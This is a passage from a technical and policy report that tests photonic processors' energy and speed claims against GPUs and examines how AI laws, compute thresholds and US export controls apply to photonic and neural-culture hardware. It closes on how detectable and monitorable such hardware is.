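| Q.ANT's NPU Gen 2+ | Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer | A modified language model, with a GPU | Not stated |
| Peking University's interconnect | Carries data only | AI inference on FPGAs | Does not apply |

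## Checking energy and speed claims for photonic processors

Lumai advertises up to 90% lower energy use for its optical server, and Q.ANT promises a 30-fold energy saving for its photonic card. A buyer can't judge either figure without knowing which parts of the machine it covers, which competing hardware it is measured against, and at what numerical precision.

### Drawing the boundary

A photonic processor uses electricity in many places besides the optical circuit. The laser wastes most of what it draws. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, by researchers at IBM and two German universities, assumes that a laser mounted on a silicon chip turns about 9% of its electricity into light. The converters, modulators and amplifiers also need power, and if tiny heaters hold the weights, they draw power continuously. Memory and a host computer add more, and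 nearly all of this electricity becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove.

Companies' energy claims often cover only part of the system. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) says its photonic circuits eliminate on-chip heat and cooling requirements. That can only apply to the optical circuit, since the card around it draws 150 watts.

Published efficiency figures for photonic designs differ by orders of magnitude. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a 2026 review, this is mainly because teams make different assumptions about the task, the precision and which parts to include.

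### Lightmatter's figures

Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. Dividing by the total of 79.6 watts gives 0.82 TOPS per watt, but adding the two counts the laser as perfectly efficient. If the 78 watts don't already include the laser's electricity, a 9% efficient laser would need about 18 more watts to produce that light, reducing the result to 0.68 TOPS per watt.

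The table compares this with the earlier NVIDIA figures. It also gives the energy per operation in femtojoules (fJ), or millionths of a billionth of a joule. One TOPS per watt corresponds to 1,000 fJ per operation.

| Hardware | Precision | TOPS per watt | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, perfect laser | 16 bits | 0.82 | 1,215 fJ |
| Lightmatter, 9% efficient laser | 16 bits | 0.68 | 1,460 fJ |
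| Whole Rubin site | 16 bits | 1.6 | 625 fJ |
| One B200 GPU | 8 bits | 4.5 | 222 fJ |
| Whole Rubin site | 8 bits | 7 | 143 fJ |
| Whole Rubin site | 4 bits | 14 | 71 fJ |

At 16 bits, the Rubin site does about twice as many operations per joule as Lightmatter's processor, even though the Rubin figure covers the whole site and Lightmatter's leaves out the two Intel host processors in each server. Lightmatter calls its number format 16-bit, but its earlier simulations of the format used 8-bit weights and inputs. The 8-bit rows may therefore be the fairer comparison, and in them the Rubin site does more than eight times as many operations per joule.

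Dumé wrote that the processor matches electronic chips in raw performance. It roughly matches them in accuracy but not in speed, because a single B200 does about 70 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

Analogue computing can be efficient without using light. The IBM and Heidelberg comparison lists IBM's Hermes chip, which multiplies with electric currents, at 9.76 TOPS per watt and Lightmatter's processor at 0.81. Photonic processors therefore have to beat electronic analogue chips as well as GPUs.

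### Why large matrices help

As noted earlier, larger matrices get more multiplications out of each converter: n inputs and n outputs support n² multiplications and about as many additions. If each input costs $E_{\text{in}}$ and each output costs $E_{\text{out}}$, including its amplifier, the conversion energy per operation is:

$$\frac{n\,(E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}})}{2n^2} = \frac{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}{2n}$$

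Doubling n halves it. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* gives realistic numbers for hardware running at 10 billion samples per second. The input converter uses 16 fJ for each level it can distinguish, and the output converter uses 50 fJ per level. The amplifier draws 30 milliwatts, or 3,000 fJ per sample. Eight bits means 256 levels, so an input and an output together use 4,096 + 12,800 + 3,000, or about 19,900 fJ.

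| Matrix size | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 4-bit inputs, 8-bit outputs | 4-bit inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 155 fJ | 125 fJ | 32 fJ |
| 128 × 128 | 78 fJ | 63 fJ | 16 fJ |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.9 fJ | 3.9 fJ | 1.0 fJ |

At 8 bits, a 64-by-64 processor would use more energy on conversion alone than the Rubin site uses in total (143 fJ). At 2,048 by 2,048, conversion would use almost no energy by comparison.

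Other energy uses, such as holding the weights, don't shrink this way. Each weight takes part in two operations per step, however large the matrix is. If a heater uses 25 milliwatts to hold that weight, it adds 1,250 fJ to each operation at 10 billion steps per second. A 2-milliwatt heater still adds 100 fJ. Large matrices therefore make a processor efficient only if the weights hold their values with little or no power.

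Laser power also limits efficiency, because each input's light has to reach every output. In the IBM and Heidelberg model, doubling n raises the laser power 2.8 times for microrings and 5.7 times for a grid of modulators, while the number of operations rises fourfold. Microrings therefore become more efficient as they get larger, but grids eventually become less efficient. The team estimates a maximum of about 15 TOPS per watt for microrings, 10 for interferometer meshes and 0.4 for grids.

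Guo, Lumai's chief executive, argues that computation grows with the square of the matrix size while energy grows "at most linearly". That is right for the energy the converters use but looks optimistic for the laser. Lumai's lenses avoid the losses inside a chip, but they still have to spread every input over all the outputs.

### What each bit of precision costs

Even a perfect detector needs a minimum amount of light. Because of the random arrival of photons described earlier, a count that averages N varies by about √N. To tell apart $2^b$ brightness levels, the gap between levels has to be at least as big as this variation:

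$$\frac{N}{2^b} \ge \sqrt{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge 2^{2b}$$

An 8-bit output needs 2¹⁶, or 65,536, photons. At 1,550 nanometres, the infrared wavelength common in telecoms, each photon carries about 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the output needs at least 8.4 femtojoules (fJ). A 4-bit output needs only 256 photons, or 0.03 fJ, while a 16-bit output needs 4.3 billion photons, or 550,000 fJ.

The 8.4 fJ is the energy for one output, and all the operations behind that output share it. In a 128-by-128 matrix, each output takes 256 operations, so the energy per operation is about 0.03 fJ. The lens system described earlier could use less than one photon per multiplication for the same reason. A company that counts only the light can therefore quote a very low energy figure that is still accurate.

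Real detectors need far more light than photon noise alone would require, because their amplifiers add electrical noise. The IBM and Heidelberg team requires an output signal 50 times larger than the noise. If photon noise were the only noise, 2,500 photons, or 0.3 fJ, would be enough. With a typical amplifier at a billion samples per second, the team calculates that the detector needs about 22 microwatts of light, or 22 fJ per sample, which is roughly 70 times as much. If only a tenth of the light gets through the chip and the laser is 9% efficient, delivering those 22 fJ takes about 2,400 fJ of electricity.

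Each extra bit of precision doubles the energy the converters use. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* calls the result a "precision wall". In its simulations, input converters and modulators used more energy than the laser or data movement.

### The case for photonics at scale

Supporters reply that today's chips are too small to judge the technology by. *Optical Transformers*, a study from Cornell University and NTT Research, argues that optical multipliers work best on very large matrices, which makes large language models a natural application. The table above supports this. Lightmatter's current cores are 128 by 128, and Dumé reports that the design could grow to 512 by 512, which would cut conversion energy per operation to a quarter.

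They also point out that AI needs less and less precision. This helps photonics more than it helps GPUs. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the Rubin site's efficiency, but it cuts photonic conversion energy to about a fifth if the outputs also drop to 4 bits. If the output converter stays at 8 bits to hold the larger sums, conversion energy falls by only 19%.

Simulations also lend some support to the case for photonic processors. The 2026 review compared three simulated designs, each with eight 8-by-8 cores working at 8 bits. One, which uses fast modulators for both sets of numbers and reuses each converted input many times, was more energy-efficient than a B200. The review's lead author also led the work on that design, and the team used its own simulator, so the result needs an independent check, preferably on hardware. The other two designs, a mesh and a set of microrings, lost much of their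 advantage to conversion, data movement and control.

*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) also favours photonic hardware, mostly for its speed. It finds much higher throughput than in electronic designs, but only "competitive" energy efficiency.

### How much the rest of the machine allows

Suppose matrix arithmetic takes a share f of a system's energy, and optics makes that part s times cheaper. The whole system then saves:

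$$\text{saving} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With f at 70% and s at 10, the saving is 63%. Engineers know the same rule for computing speed as Amdahl's law.

| Share of energy in matrix arithmetic | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 69% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 94% | 95% |

The last column shows the most that any optical improvement can save. Arithmetic that uses a tenth of the energy would cut the total by 90% only if the machine spent all its energy on matrix arithmetic, and no real machine does.

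Q.ANT's tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich show the same effect in practice. Its second-generation card multiplied matrices more than 50 times as fast as its first, but ran the image network ResNet-18 only 25 times as fast. If both figures are exact, steps other than matrix multiplication took about 2% of the network's running time on the first card and about half on the second.

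### Latency, throughput and memory

Latency is the time it takes to get one result, and throughput is the number of results per second. Photonic processors are strongest on latency, because light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond.

A fast single result doesn't imply high throughput. If one pass through Lightelligence's 64-by-64 machine takes five nanoseconds, and each pass can start only after the previous one ends, the machine does 2 × 64 × 64 operations every five nanoseconds, or 1.6 trillion per second. A Rubin GPU does over 10,000 times as many per second at 8 bits. The photonic machine could still finish a small optimization problem first, since a GPU takes far longer than five nanoseconds just to start a job. For a data centre serving many users, throughput matters more.

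Faster optical computation would do little to speed up text generation for a single user. A language model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and nearly all of the time per token goes to reading the weights, as calculated earlier. An optical processor has to fetch the same weights from the same kind of memory.

Arithmetic is the main limit on the speed of processing a prompt, called prefill, which is why Lumai aims its server at this step. If Llama 70B with 8-bit weights processes a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a Rubin GPU can read the weights in 3.6 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 80 milliseconds. Serving many users at once also increases the arithmetic done for each weight read during text generation, though the chip must still read each conversation's stored context separately.

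But long prompts also increase the share of computation spent on attention, which multiplies two sets of numbers that are both new for each text. Hardware that relies on loading weights once and reusing them many times gains less on this step. The problem is severe for an interferometer mesh, because an ordinary processor can take 1.5 milliseconds just to calculate the settings for a 12-by-12 matrix. Lumai's design isn't a mesh, but the company should state whether its optical engine handles attention.

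### Lumai's 90%

Lumai's energy claim appears in several versions. Its launch post, *A first for optical compute* (2026), claims "up to 90% lower energy consumption than conventional architectures". Guo wrote of a roughly tenfold reduction in energy per inference, or about 90%. Lumai's *The matrix math that's breaking your inference stack* limits the tenfold figure to the "matrix-heavy prefill workloads it targets". This last version is the most careful, and the limit matters to a buyer because if prefill takes half the energy of a typical request, saving 90% of it cuts the total by only 45%.

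The 90% figure also can't have started as a measurement of Lumai's Iris Nova server. Optics & Photonics News' *Lumai Lands Funds to Push 3D Optical Computing* reported it, along with a 50-fold speed-up, in April 2025, a year before the server launched.

Lumai specifies an efficiency of up to 100 TOPS per watt, or a billion billion operations per second within 10 kilowatts, for its next two servers, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra. Compared with the Rubin site, this would save 93% of the energy at 8 bits and 86% at 4 bits, so 90% is a reasonable summary of what Lumai hopes to achieve, if the 10 kilowatts cover the whole system.

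The target of 100 TOPS per watt is physically plausible. It allows 10 fJ per operation. With a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, conversion would use about half of that energy at 8 bits and a tenth at 4 bits. The rest would have to power the laser, memory, digital processor and cooling, which looks tight at 8 bits but much easier at 4 bits.

### Q.ANT's 30-fold saving

Q.ANT's claim covers a much smaller part of the system. A chart on its product page compares 76 fJ for its 8-bit optical technology with 2,300 fJ for conventional chips, a ratio of 30. In a press release, Q.ANT (2026) says only that its hardware "target[s]" 30-fold efficiency for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level".

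Q.ANT's *The Photonic AI Accelerator* (2026), the data sheet from June, lists 8 billion operations per second at 150 watts for the whole card. That is about 19 million fJ per operation, nearly 250,000 times the figure in the chart. The card works with 16-bit numbers, and at that precision the Rubin site uses about 30,000 times less energy per operation. Even if the light used no energy, the card's energy per operation would not change noticeably.

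The conventional chip in the chart is also a weak baseline. Q.ANT doesn't identify it, but a whole B200, including its memory, uses about 222 fJ per 8-bit operation, a tenth of the chart's 2,300 fJ. Compared with the B200, 76 fJ is about a threefold advantage, or sixfold if Q.ANT counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

Q.ANT advertised an advantage of "at least 30x" over digital hardware for its first card (Q.ANT, 2024) and "up to 30x" for its second (Q.ANT, 2025). But in the Leibniz tests, the second card used one-sixth as much energy as the first on typical workloads. If the first card had been 30 times better than digital hardware, the second should be about 180 times better. The press release that reported those tests also included a figure of "up to 90x" savings for photonic computing in general, without a measurement to support it.

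Q.ANT fairly objects that counting operations undervalues its card. The optics can compute in one step some nonlinear functions that would take a digital chip many steps, so a network designed for the card needs fewer operations. In the company's image-learning example, such a network used about 250 million operations, against 670 million for an ordinary one, which is a factor of less than three. Even if each optical operation replaced 100 digital ones, the Rubin site would still be about 300 times more efficient.

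In that example, the nonlinear network runs 1.5 times as fast as the linear one on Q.ANT's card, but 45 times slower than the linear one on an ordinary processor. Each pair of bars in the chart has its own scale, so the chart doesn't show whether the card is faster than the processor.

Q.ANT expects rapid progress and aims to reach 100 trillion operations per second (TOPS) by 2028. At 150 watts, that would be 0.67 TOPS per watt, less than half the Rubin site's current 16-bit figure. To match that figure, the company would also have to cut the card's power sharply.

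### The missing measurements

SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* describes how the InferenceX benchmark reports the energy that AI chips use per token and per successful query. It separates measured energy from the power that a data centre sets aside for a machine, and it withholds results when the power readings are unreliable or it isn't clear what they cover. Photonic companies could report their machines in the same way. For now, these are the main gaps:

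| Needed for a fair comparison | Lumai's Iris Nova | Q.ANT's second-generation card |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole server during a named task | Not published | 150 watts for the card only |
| Speed on that task | "Real time"; no tokens per second | 8 billion operations per second; no GPU on the same task |
| Named rival | "GPU-based equivalents" | "8 bit CMOS" (conventional chips) |
| Accuracy at the stated precision | Not published | "Sufficient" for current AI |
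| Energy of the optical and electronic parts | Not published | 76 fJ for the optical operation; no breakdown for the card |

The test should also include idle periods. Lasers, heaters and stabilizing circuits may have to stay on while a server waits for requests, so a machine that looks efficient at full load could lose much of its advantage when it is busy only a third of the time.

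## Deciding whether AI laws and export rules apply

AI laws mostly depend on what a system is for and how much computation was used to train it, while export rules depend on the hardware. The owner of a photonic server or a neural culture therefore has to check whether it counts as an AI system or model, whether its training passed a compute threshold, and whether the hardware is on a control list.

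### Is it an AI system or a model?

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition doesn't mention chips, so a network on a photonic processor qualifies just as it would on a GPU. The status of neural cultures is less clear, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat biological systems as machine-based if they provide computational capacity. A culture that plays a game through an encoder and a decoder probably meets that test. Even if the cells only relay a signal, trained software around them could make the whole set-up an AI system.

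The EU AI Act imposes few requirements on a system just because it counts as AI. Its strictest rules for systems depend on their use, for example in hiring, policing or border control, not on training compute. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, which covers most current work with neural cultures.

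General-purpose AI models have separate rules. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute.

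Specialized models are not general-purpose AI models, even above 10²³ FLOPs. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists transcription, weather forecasting and gaming models as examples. A culture that only plays Pong or Doom would therefore not qualify as general-purpose, however its computation was counted.

### Does the training pass a threshold?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, and its provider has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

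The example in the table is a language model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOPs, plus language, image or video output | In force | Above |
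| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOPs | In force | Above, by 3.6 times |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force | Below, at 36% |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | From 1 January 2027 | Below, at 36% |

Both state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could exceed the compute threshold and still avoid most of the work. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

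The Commission's guidance allows two ways to count operations, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A provider can calculate them from the model's architecture, as above, or from GPU use, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. By the second method, 1,000 Rubin GPUs running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed would need about 60 days to train the example model.

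### Does the count change if light does the multiplying?

The architecture method gives the same operation count whether a model is trained on photonic or electronic chips, because the formula's only variables are the number of weights and the number of tokens. Its factor of six can still apply, since the three-pass optical training method described earlier takes two operations per weight in each pass.

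Tracking hardware use is less straightforward, because the Heidelberg rack averaged four runs of each multiplication to reduce noise. If a developer trained the example model that way, the hardware would perform 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the thresholds in California and New York. The three extra runs don't add to what the model learns, so the architecture method gives the more sensible count.

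A developer might also argue that light doesn't perform floating-point operations, because the AI Act defines these as mathematical operations involving floating-point numbers, and a beam's brightness isn't a floating-point number. On the Heidelberg rack, only 1–2.5% of the operations were digital. If the same share applied to the example model's training, counting only digital operations would give 3.6–9 × 10²³ FLOPs, well below the systemic-risk threshold.

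That argument is weak. The weights and inputs start and end as ordinary digital numbers, and the finished model would be just as capable as one trained on GPUs. The Commission could also respond without settling what counts as FLOP. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a model can be classed as a systemic risk on other criteria. The Act's criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users, and the cost, duration or energy use of training can stand in for an operation count.

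For now the question is mostly theoretical because the thresholds count operations used in training, and today's photonic processors are built for inference. Even 10,000 of Lightmatter's processors running at full speed would need 21 months to do 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Running a GPU-trained model on an optical server doesn't change its count. A model with 70 billion weights trained on the same 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it remains below the EU's systemic-risk threshold whether it runs on GPUs or an optical server.

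### How US export rules score a chip

The United States restricts exports of fast AI chips through eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, in which each type of product has a code. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" above certain limits. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

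MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so TPP is the advertised TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip works at several precisions, its TPP is the highest of the values calculated for each.

| Hardware | TOPS | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT's second-generation card | 0.008 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
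| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |

A score of 4,800 puts a chip in the most tightly controlled group. Lightmatter's processor reaches 22% of that. The formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, so the processor's score would fall to 524 if officials decided that its multiplications really use 8-bit inputs.

Some chips with a TPP below 4,800 also fall under 3A090, but none below 1,600 do. Between those two values, control depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic chips made with advanced, non-planar transistors, so a separate photonic chip may not count towards it. For example, a future hybrid could have a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of advanced digital circuits beside a much larger optical chip. If the optical chip is excluded, the density is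 6.7, above the limit of 5.92 for the most tightly controlled group.

Lightmatter could exceed 4,800 by enlarging the cores in its existing design. Going from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 in each core would multiply the score by 16, to about 16,800, if the processor kept the same number of steps per second.

It would then matter whether a photonic core is a "digital processing unit". Read literally, the term excludes a core that multiplies with light. But the formula adds up "all processing units" on the circuit, without the word "digital", and the entry's examples include neural processors and in-memory processors. Lightmatter's product also contains many digital circuits, including those that sum the results of the multiplications. An exporter near the limit should ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs these controls, for an official classification.

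A lens-based machine may fall outside 3A090 because it isn't an integrated circuit. The 2,048-by-2,048 design from Lumai and the National University of Singapore would score about 268,000 at 4 bits, nearly twice a Rubin GPU's score. If anyone builds it, its optical part could still fall outside 3A090, which covers the GPU.

The 50 billion transistors in Lightmatter's processor could complicate its export even before its speed is considered. When a chip factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, it must presume that 3A090 applies unless it can show otherwise. One way is to show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or somewhat more in later years if it has no high-bandwidth memory. Lightmatter's processor exceeds these limits, so if its digital parts fall under this rule, the factory would need a statement of the TPP from an approved or authorized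 designer.

### Optical and neural computers already have an entry

Entry 4A004 lists "optical computers" and "neural computers" with no minimum speed, so even a slow machine can need a licence for some destinations, including China. Some shipments worth up to $5,000 are exempt. The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, so Britain, Germany and Australia have equivalent entries. Companies such as Lumai, Q.ANT and Cortical Labs need to check those national lists too.

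An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements" must be "based on directly coupled optical devices". Every photonic processor in this report meets the first condition, but the second is harder to apply. In the MIT chip, light passes from layer to layer without becoming digital data, which is close to the definition. Lightmatter's processor turns its results into electrical signals after each multiplication, so its maker could argue that its optical devices aren't directly coupled.

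The definition of a neural computer has a similar problem. It covers devices "designed or modified to mimic" neurons and describes these devices as able to change the strength and number of their connections based on earlier data. A culture of living neurons does this when it learns, but it is made of neurons rather than designed to mimic them. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, so the CL1's maker should get a ruling before assuming that the entry doesn't apply.

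Photonic hardware that only carries data falls under different rules. Entry 4A003 includes equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. Peking University's interconnect runs at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. A similar American product would be well over the limit but might not be covered, because the entry excludes internal connections and some network equipment.

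Export rules can also apply because of the other chips in a photonic system. Entry 4A090 covers any computer that contains a chip above the 3A090 limits, and explicitly includes analogue and hybrid computers. If a photonic card is in a server with a GPU above those limits, the whole server is controlled even if the card isn't.

### What changed in November 2026

New US rules took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout, but it concerns the same chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) doesn't list the TPP formula or the 4,800 limit among the changes.

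Under the biggest change, which concerns renting, exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 GPUs. About 86 Rubin GPUs would also reach it.

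Reaching 12 million would take about 11,450 of Lightmatter's processors. However, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the covered hardware as 3A090 chips other than memory, 4A090 computers and related items that meet the same performance limits. An optical computer that falls only under 4A004 isn't on the list, so if a provider had enough photonic computing available, a company in China could rent a large amount of it without triggering this rule.

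The rule also ended the only US export control based on training compute. The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced that control in January 2025 for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025), but BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is now gone, along with two exceptions that still appear in the August text of the control list. An older compliance guide is worth checking against the November rule.

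### A culture without an operation count

Neither the AI thresholds nor the TPP formula works for a CL1, because nobody can yet convert its neurons' activity into FLOPs and neurons have no bit length.

A rough upper estimate is still possible. Carlsmith's highest plausible figure for matching a human brain was 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. A CL1 has about 200,000 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion, so the culture's share by neuron count is about 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per second. Over the CL1's maximum advertised life of six months, this comes to about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, even if all of that time counts as training.

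| Hardware, running for six months | Upper estimate | Share of the EU's 10²³ criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One CL1 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 0.004% |
| The planned Singapore site, with 1,000 units | 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 4% |

The estimate is crude because it divides a brain's computing power by its number of neurons, and a dish of neurons lacks most of a brain's structure. But it would have to be too low by a factor of about 27,000 for a single CL1 to reach even the lowest threshold. The lack of an operation count is a gap in the law, but it doesn't currently leave a powerful system outside the rules.

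Other rules can still apply. If a company used a culture to help screen job applicants, whether the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems applied would depend on the screening, not the cells.

### Do compute thresholds fail for brain-like hardware?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that the problem extends well beyond living tissue to neuromorphic chips, which are electronic chips that borrow ideas from the brain. Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more FLOPs mean more capability and more risk. But many neuromorphic chips compute with spikes, and only in response to events, so a capable system might register very few FLOPs. Some also keep learning while in use, so there may be no finished training run to count.

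The main evidence comes from IBM's NorthPole chip. Sixteen of these cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens per second. Each card produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 GPU, with 2.5 times less delay. Kashif and colleagues conclude that FLOP-based rules can't capture this advantage.

NorthPole is a poor example, though. Its operations are easy to count because it does ordinary low-precision matrix arithmetic, and a model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion operations per token on any chip. At 28,356 tokens per second, the 16 cards perform about 170 trillion operations per second. The model's training compute also doesn't depend on which chip runs it, so a chip that uses less energy per operation makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't move it below a training threshold.

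The efficiency comparison also favors NorthPole. The H100 handled one request at a time, which leaves most of its arithmetic circuits idle, while the NorthPole system handled 28 at once. NorthPole used 4-bit numbers throughout, but the H100 used 16-bit numbers for the data passing through the network.

The argument mostly fails for photonic processors for the same reason. They run networks with a known number of weights, so the operation count can be worked out from the architecture. Cheap optical arithmetic could bring more developers above the thresholds by letting them afford more training. The count would be harder to get for a machine that replaces ordinary layers with physical effects that have no obvious digital equivalent. Q.ANT's optical functions are a mild case of this. In the company's own example, they cut the operation count by a factor of less than three, and dividing 3.6 ×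 10²⁵ by three still leaves more than 10²⁵.

The argument is much stronger for tissue, whose activity can't be converted into FLOPs and which may keep changing for as long as it lives. If cultures really learn more from each example than digital models do, a future system could also become capable with far less computation. But the evidence for faster learning comes from very simple games, and nobody has shown that a culture has any of the abilities these laws are meant to control.

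Kashif and colleagues also warn that export controls based on compute may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. They overlook entry 4A004, whose definition of a neural computer closely fits a chip that adjusts its own connections. They also treat the 2023 US executive order on AI as current in their survey of the law, but another order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

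As a replacement for FLOPs, they suggest publishing the energy each chip uses per answer on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, against 10–30 millijoules for a GPU. These figures would help buyers, but energy use is a poor guide to danger. A digit reader is harmless at any energy, and a CL1 that uses 136 joules to choose a move in a grid isn't more dangerous than Loihi 2. Their other suggestion, to log how many of a chip's connections change during use, is better suited to systems that keep learning. This would be easy on a photonic processor, because its weights are in digital memory, but no instrument can count every changed synapse in a culture.

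### Thresholds as a first filter

The best reply to this criticism is that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can't test every model in depth, and compute is one of the few things they can estimate before training starts. Ansari lists its practical advantages: large training runs need a lot of power and are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

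The EU already uses its threshold this way. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, its provider can try to show that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves. It may need to, because the compute used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

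A compute threshold can still miss some models. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. A developer can also improve a small model without passing the threshold by training it on a large model's outputs, a method called distillation. Both weaknesses exist with ordinary GPUs and don't depend on photonic or biological hardware.

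Capability tests can catch some of what the filter misses, and they work on any hardware. An evaluator can give a model the same cybersecurity or biology tasks whether it runs on a GPU or an optical server. If noise changes the model's answers on the optical server, it needs a separate test there, because the GPU results may not carry over. For a cell culture, the evaluator would have to test the cells, encoder and decoder together, and repeat the test if the cells kept learning.

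These tests take time and money, so regulators would still need a reason to start one. For hardware without an operation count, that reason could be a demonstrated ability. For example, a developer might have to notify the regulator once a system can write working software or hold a general conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. No neural culture is close to doing either, while a large language model on an optical server would already qualify.

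## Monitoring and controlling AI on unconventional hardware

A law or an export rule only works if somebody can find the machine, see what it is doing and stop it if necessary. Regulators can rely on several features of GPUs and the industry that makes them to do this. Photonic processors share most of these features, but neural cultures share few.

### Four properties that make hardware governable

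Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing hardware is the easiest part of AI to govern, because data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can copy. They name four properties that make hardware easier to govern. Large AI installations are hard to hide (detectability), and whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them (excludability). Chips and their operations are easy to count (quantifiability), and only a few firms make the essential parts (supply chain concentration).

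They rate AI hardware high on all four. The other two columns apply the same tests to photonic processors and neural cultures.

| Property | GPUs | Photonic processors | Neural cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | High today, lower if they become much more efficient | Low |
| Excludability | High | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | High for ordinary networks | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Low |

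Electricity use is the easiest trace to follow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts. Lightmatter's processors would be no easier to hide, because matching that cluster's peak 16-bit speed would take about 302,000 of them, drawing 24 megawatts before counting the host processors. At Lightmatter's maximum of 64 per rack, they would fill about 4,700 racks. If an optical machine did the same work on a tenth of the energy, as Lumai advertises, the site would still draw about 2.5 megawatts, as much as roughly 2,000 American homes. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so the site's heat signature would also fall to about a tenth.

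Monitoring power use would not find neural cultures, because they draw too little. It would take 1.1 million CL1s to draw as much power as the GPU cluster. The planned Singapore site, with about 1,000 units, would draw only slightly more than two eight-GPU H100 servers, which use 10.2 kilowatts each. A regulator would have to track sales of cells, electrode arrays and finished machines instead.

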